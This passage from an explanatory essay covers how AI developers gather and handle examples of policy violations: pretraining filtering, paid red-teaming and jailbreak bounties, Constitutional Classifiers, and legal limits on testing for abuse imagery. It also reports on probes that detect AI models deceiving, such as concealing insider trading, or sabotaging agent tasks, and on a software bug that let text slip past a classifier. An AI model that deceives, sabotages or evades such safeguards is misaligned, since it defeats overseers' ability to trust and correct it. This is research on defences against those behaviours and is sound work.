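With markers, the model learns the two parts on the right separately, and the developer can ask for only the first. Inoculation prompting uses the same approach at a later stage of training. With either method, the model can still produce the bad text under some conditions.

Pratyush Maini and colleagues went further in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) by rewriting the text. They put some harmful topics in an educational setting, like a classroom discussion. They turned the most harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a user's harmful request and explains the danger. They also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so that the model wouldn't associate refusals with only one format. These conversations resemble the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, but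 the model trains on them while it is still learning about the subject.

The best time to introduce such material seems to depend on how the developer will use the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the timing and then measured how often attacks on the finished chatbots succeeded. With ordinary text generation, introducing the material in the middle of pretraining produced the safest models. With SafeBeam, which steers text generation away from continuations the model itself classifies as harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. That may be because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize harm, and starting early gives the model more training in it.

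### Missing knowledge and missing recognition

These two policies for pretraining data address different kinds of prohibition, despite their apparent conflict. A model may obey a rule because it can't produce the forbidden thing, or because it recognizes the thing and does something else.

Making a biological weapon requires many specific facts that are hard to guess. A model without those facts can't reveal them, even if it hasn't learned that they are dangerous. A model doesn't need to be trained on the forbidden material to follow prohibitions like this, and *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that leaving the material out makes the model safer.

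An insult, by contrast, consists of ordinary words. A model trained on text without insults could still write one by accident, or repeat a user's slur without recognizing it. Removing insults from the training text makes a model much worse at recognizing them but only slightly less able to produce them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would also be harder to correct. Discrimination, manipulation and bad advice are probably similar, since each can consist entirely of harmless-looking sentences.

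Hacking is somewhere in between. Some of it depends on specific knowledge that Moonshot could remove, but much of it follows from skills that a good programming assistant needs.

Filtering helps even less with rules about information that arrives during a conversation. A bank's chatbot learns a customer's balance when it looks up the account, and no filter on its pretraining data could have removed that number. Similarly, a filtered model that can search the web can still find papers on dangerous biology. It may even be worse than an unfiltered model at noticing that it shouldn't pass on what it found, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this.

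A developer could combine the two policies by removing instructions for making a weapon while keeping text that explains what such weapons are and why nobody should help make them. The refusal conversations in *Safety Pretraining* are close to this if the refusals leave out the harmful details. This approach may have side effects, since Enkhbayar's prose descriptions of security holes seemed to make a model write more code with such holes. But those descriptions explained how the holes work, and a model needs much less detail to learn to recognize a request for a weapon than to build one.

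## Where violation examples come from and how they are handled

Each example in a bank's file of past breaches records a time when a customer's private details reached someone who shouldn't have had them. A developer who needs more examples can wait for more breaches, pay people to provoke violations under controlled conditions, or have a model write examples. These sources differ in who gets hurt, how closely the examples resemble real violations, and which violations they miss. For some prohibitions, the law also limits who may make or possess examples of violations.

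### Incident records and user logs

Incident records are usually the most realistic source, because each entry describes something a person or system actually did. Copying a record can add to the harm the victims have already suffered. The bank's file contains the leaked balances, so everyone who labels it sees them, and a chatbot trained to predict the file might repeat them to a customer.

Records also contain only what somebody noticed. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, keeps a database of all the child sexual abuse material found in UK police investigations, which now holds millions of files. Border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The scan recognizes only files in the database, so it misses newly made images. New rules from the regulator Ofcom would require large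 platforms to detect abuse material that nobody has recorded before, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). Because a list of known files can't identify new material, platforms would need detectors that generalize from known examples.

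Logs of ordinary use show how people phrase their requests, and they include violations that nobody reported. But violations are rare in them. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, people would have to read about 500,000 conversations to find 500 violations. Developers therefore often run a filter first, as *WildTeaming at Scale* did, but the dataset then overrepresents the kinds of violations the filter catches well. Suppose a log contains 500 blunt violating requests and 500 disguised ones, and the filter catches 90% of the blunt ones and 10% of the disguised ones. The dataset will contain 450 blunt requests and only 50 disguised ones, so a detector trained on it will get few examples of the kind the filter usually misses.

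The people in the logs also didn't write their messages to train a classifier. For the pool of harmless examples in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected text from outside contractors instead of using customer conversations.

### Paying people to attack

In *red-teaming*, people try to make a model misbehave so that developers can record the failures. Anthropic published an early large collection of 38,961 such attempts with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice that involved no violence.

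The researchers compared four types of model in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model, the second was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the third chose among several draft answers, and the fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Larger models of the fourth type were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference for the others.

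As a model improves, each hour of human effort produces fewer violations, which is good for safety but makes data collection harder. A developer can attack a weaker model instead, but many of the recorded violations will be ones that the stronger model wouldn't commit.

Only the testers see the harmful answers, so nobody outside the project gets hurt. How realistic the tests are depends on the testers. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends imitating how bad actors really misuse systems, within the limits of the law. Crowdworkers with a few minutes per task and no wish to hurt anyone are bad at imitating a determined criminal.

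Offering money can narrow the gap. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by safety classifiers, and offered up to $15,000. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that reliably extracts detailed answers to nearly all such questions. They reasoned that someone without training would need many correct answers to build a weapon, so one success would matter much less.

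The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). No one got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, no one got more than six.

One report looked like a success at first, but the cause was a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens to the user after the classifier flagged an answer. A larger dataset of forbidden requests wouldn't have revealed the bug, because the classifier had made the right decision. Human attackers test the whole system, including parts the developers didn't think to examine.

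### Constitutional Classifiers

Collecting attacks from people is too slow when a developer needs tens of thousands of examples soon after learning about a new threat. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers largely on text that language models wrote from a list of rules. They call the list a *constitution*, though it differs from the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. The list sorts subjects into permitted and forbidden categories. The version for chemical weapons forbids purifying restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

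The pipeline turns these categories into labeled examples:

1. A *helpful-only* model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples without changing their meaning.
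5. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, a process called *automated red-teaming*.
6. The researchers add harmless text from other sources.

The harmful and harmless answers to a request share its subject, like the matched examples in refusal training. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the list and run the pipeline again.

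One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The output classifier has to stop a harmful answer partway through, but each training label applies to a whole answer. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability p that the full answer will be harmful. The loss adds −log p at each token of a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) at each token of a harmless one. Another loss term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, which prevents it from changing too much.

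Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing p with its running maximum, the highest value so far. If the first three values are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would have stopped the answer at the second token, so a lower value afterward makes no difference to the user. Training on the running maximum matches how the system stops answers and worked better in their tests, although only tokens that set a new maximum then contribute to learning.

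The bounty tested an early version that was impractical for everyday use because it refused too many harmless requests. For a more practical version, the researchers used the chemical-weapons constitution to train classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an automated test using attacks kept out of the training data, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

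These results are impressive, but the best evidence for robustness and for practicality comes from different systems. People spent thousands of hours trying to break the early version and failed, but it refused too much. The practical version passed an automated test for which models wrote the grading criteria. A classifier that learned from model-written attacks may do better on that kind of test than against people with $15,000 at stake.

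Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. A classifier that needs little computing power checks all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a more demanding one, which reads each answer together with the request. Refusals on real traffic fell to 0.05%, and the system used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the more demanding classifier on everything. Red-teamers tested the new system for about 1,700 hours, so the evidence on robustness, refusals and computing power now comes from much more similar systems.

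Model-written examples are cheap to produce, and few people have to read them. Their main weakness is that they cover only what the rules mention or the model generates. For example, if a bank's rules don't list hints about a customer's wealth, the bank will get no examples of such hints. Automated red-teaming has a similar limit because it starts from known techniques and keeps only the attempts that a grader scores as successful.

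### Longer rules and more consistent labels

One response is to write more rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier built from 46 constitution files. Of these, 29 describe harmful subjects and harmless content near the boundary, and 17 describe harmless content that every policy should allow. Each subject has one of four risk tiers, which determines how wide its harmless boundary is in the training data.

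The files contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, an average of exactly six per category. That looks more like the result of filling in a template than a survey of how harm varies. A developer can still use the long list to find gaps by counting the examples in each subcategory, but this won't reveal subcategories that nobody thought of.

Detailed rules can also help people and models agree on labels. Some of the 81.68% agreement among the *BeaverTails* crowdworkers would have occurred by chance, and a common way to correct for this is *Cohen's kappa*:

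κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two people who labeled at random in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time. If 81.68% is the agreement between two typical workers, κ is about 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when violations are rare. Suppose two people each flag 20 of 1,000 conversations, but only five conversations are flagged by both. They agree on 970 conversations, or 97%, yet κ is only about 0.23. If a dataset used the first person's flagged conversations as its examples of violations, the second person would consider 15 of the 20 acceptable.

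*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives each category its own long definition, with more than 300 lines for harassment. The researchers kept a rule only if removing it would leave some borderline case undecided. A language model reads the full definition before labeling each conversation. The aim is for labels to follow the definition rather than the labeler's own opinion.

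But consistent labels can still be wrong. If the definition wrongly permits something, every label will repeat the mistake. In this system, the test suite also comes from the same document, so a detector could pass every test and still miss the violations that the definition wrongly permits. Some of the test cases should come from people who haven't read the rules, or from real incidents.

### Do staged violations resemble real ones?

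Many kinds of violations by AI agents have few or no recorded incidents so far. Researchers therefore build simulated workplaces with invented colleagues, files and email accounts, and record what a model does there. The emails reach no one, so a model can leak a fake customer's balance without harming anybody. In robotics, Counterfactual KKT uses hypothetical violations that no robot carries out, even in a simulator. Designers can leave important details out of a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that the workplace is fake.

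The easiest way to get violations from a simulation is to tell the model to lie or to sabotage a program, and then label the example according to the instruction. But a detector trained on these examples might learn to recognize that the model is following an instruction to lie, and then miss a lie that the model tells without being told to.

The evidence so far is mixed but fairly encouraging. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on plain contrasts between honesty and deception. They tested it on more realistic scenarios, including one where the model acts as a trader and conceals insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered the probe insufficient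 as a robust defense, and some of the test prompts had asked the model to deceive.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) examines whether a large and varied set of easily made falsehoods can train a detector for sabotage. It distinguishes *contextual* falsehoods from *introspective* ones. If a document puts a meeting on Tuesday and the answer puts it on Thursday, anyone can label the answer from the text alone, and the example works for any model. The label for an introspective claim, such as a model's statement that it did its best on a task, depends on what was going on inside that particular model.

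Contextual falsehoods are therefore much easier to collect, and researchers can reuse them for every new model. The study trained probes on them and used the probes with a follow-up question to check each step of an agent's work. It concludes that such probes detect sabotage and also catch deception that the model never puts into words. If that holds, the probes would catch plans that a monitor reading only the model's written reasoning would miss, and developers would need far fewer examples of real sabotage.

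*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) found a limit to what carries over from invented responses to a model's own. The researchers had a model write 642 pairs of invented responses to dilemmas, with the two responses in each pair reasoning to opposite choices. They trained probes on some of these pairs and tested them on 35 responses in which the studied model had made its own choice.

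The probes could not predict the model's choice before it began reasoning. They detected the decision only as it formed during the reasoning. A detector like this could stop an agent partway through a bad plan, but it couldn't warn an operator beforehand.

Even this result probably makes synthetic data look somewhat better than it is, because the writer saw real excerpts of the model's reasoning and a description of its style. With 35 test cases, one case changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points. The study didn't test whether a probe keeps working after the model is trained further, which is common in practice.

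Until there are more such tests, a developer should keep naturally occurring violations for testing rather than use them all for training. A few dozen real cases add little to a training set of 50,000 synthetic ones, but they may be the only way to find out whether the synthetic ones were good enough.

### Images that testers may not make

Child sexual abuse imagery poses a legal problem as well as a practical one. In many countries, a developer who tests whether an image model refuses to produce such images commits a crime if the model complies.

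The UK government's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that the law prevented companies from doing this kind of testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, create a legal defense for authorized testers. The defense covers testing whether a technology can produce prohibited material and investigating whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. Section 112 lists the offenses the defense can cover, including those on indecent images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. The government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers could authorize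 AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse material online and works to remove it.

These powers have been in force since June 29, 2026, but they don't protect anyone until the minister writes regulations, Parliament approves them, and each tester then gets an authorization. The government had apparently made no regulations by early December 2026. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorized tester to break the conditions.

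A defense for testing may also not cover what a developer needs to do for training. The Act covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing, and it is unclear whether that includes keeping the resulting images to train a better detector. The regulations could settle this.

Even a list of prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards might become risky to hold. Section 75 would extend an existing ban on manuals for abusing children to cover advice on creating abuse images, and such a list could plausibly count as advice. As of August 2026, neither this section nor the new offenses of making or possessing an AI model designed to create abuse images were in force. The testing defense can cover both the ban on manuals and the new offenses.

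Testers in the United States have less protection. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported in September 2025 that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test for this. Arkansas and some other states exempt testing from their own laws, but these exemptions don't apply to federal crimes.

Using a computer to create abuse images of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades. Laws on AI-generated abuse imagery mainly target the person who uses a tool to make the image, not the company that supplies it, according to an analysis from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025). A company's own tester is in the same position as that user. US law treats some wholly invented images as protected speech, and Pfefferkorn examined which images qualify in a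 2024 legal paper. But a tester can't know in advance whether a model's output will be protected.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, proposes that Congress pass a narrow *safe harbor*, a law that shields people who test in good faith. The Department of Justice could instead promise not to prosecute them, as it did for security researchers in 2022. However, a later administration could withdraw that promise. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also asks state legislatures for a good-faith safe harbor.

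One objection is that criminals could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. This seems sensible for large developers, but it would exclude independent researchers who want to test a model without its developer's permission.

Developers can test indirectly whether a model is able to produce child sexual abuse images. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn suggests assuming that it is if it can produce both pictures of children and pictures of nude adults. Both can be legal to generate, so the tester never has to make an illegal image. But the test can't show whether a safeguard would block the abuse images, which is what a developer most needs to know.

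Removing one of the two ingredients from the training data may not be enough either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in a preliminary test, she and her colleagues filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

### Dangerous biology and chemistry

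Collecting instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon is dangerous even where holding them is legal, because anyone who steals a copy can use it. Developers have three main ways to reduce this risk.

*Proxy questions* test knowledge that a weapon maker would need but that does little harm on its own. The WMDP benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, has more than 3,600 such multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its developers removed the most sensitive ones before releasing it. A low score is good evidence that a model can't help much with a weapon, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model that could help a vaccine researcher would also get one. This overlap with legitimate research also makes proxy questions poor violation examples, since a chatbot that learned to refuse them would refuse ordinary biology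 questions.

Developers can also leave the real material with a small group of experts, who write the dangerous questions, judge the answers, and give the model's builders only the scores. The grading criteria need as much protection as the answers. Sharma and colleagues graded their model's answers against lists of what a correct dangerous answer should contain, and such a list is already a partial set of instructions.

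Finally, they can send the model to the data. Thorn builds detectors for abuse imagery with partners who are authorized to store and review the illegal files. If a detector performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for the partners to report what went wrong. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that this slows the work. The same arrangement would suit dangerous biology but would be just as slow. Engineers who can't see the mistakes also have trouble guessing which examples are missing.

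Generating the examples doesn't remove the hazard, since the Constitutional Classifiers pipeline needs a helpful-only model that knows the subject and will write about it freely. A thief would probably prefer that model to the dataset, because the model can answer follow-up questions. A company that protects its violation data should protect the model that wrote it at least as carefully.

### The people who read the examples

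Somebody usually has to look at violation examples to confirm the labels. Psychological harm from repeated exposure to abuse imagery is well documented among content moderators, police and data labelers. Red-teamers also have to think up the abuse themselves.

These people often work far from the company that uses their labels. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm for OpenAI, through a contractor, for less than $2 an hour. Some said the work had traumatized them. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* criticizes AI companies for still often outsourcing red-teaming to contractors in developing countries.

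Models can do much of the reading. Suppose a company has 100,000 generated examples and two models label each one independently. If the models agree on 95% of them, people need to read only the other 5,000, plus perhaps 1,000 random examples to look for mistakes that both models make. This cuts human exposure by 94% compared with having people read every example.

The remaining work may be harder, though, since the reviewers now see mainly difficult cases. If the random sample is too small, the company may also miss a kind of violation that neither model recognizes. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing a mistake that affects one example in 1,000. A company can also reduce the burden on reviewers without a better model, by limiting their hours, letting them decline certain subjects, and showing images blurred or in gray.

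### Publishing violations

Publishing a dataset lets other developers train on it and critics check the labels. Anthropic gave this as its reason for releasing its red-team attacks in 2022. But a dataset that can train a guard model can also train another model to misbehave, if someone trains that model to imitate the harmful answers.

The danger added by publishing violation examples depends on what people can already find. A collection of insults would help a bully very little, while a set of correct answers about nerve agents could save a weapon maker years of work. Requests are generally less dangerous than answers, so a developer can often publish forbidden requests with refusals and keep the harmful answers private. The published data then works well for training a chatbot to refuse, but less well for training a classifier that checks outputs, because the classifier has to recognize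 harmful answers.

Jailbreaks are an exception because the request itself is the dangerous part. Publishing an attack helps other companies block it, but the attack also works against every company that hasn't blocked it yet. Sharma and colleagues published their general method, results and constitutions but left out some details to protect the system. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the classifier's weights public, so anyone can run and test it, including an attacker who wants to try thousands of disguised requests in private before using one on a real service.

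Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' safety claims. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that company policies don't let outside researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor for this work. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have established rules for reporting them and some legal protection. Without something similar for AI, an outsider who wanted to check whether Anthropic's classifiers block 95% of attacks would need the company's permission and its unpublished test data.
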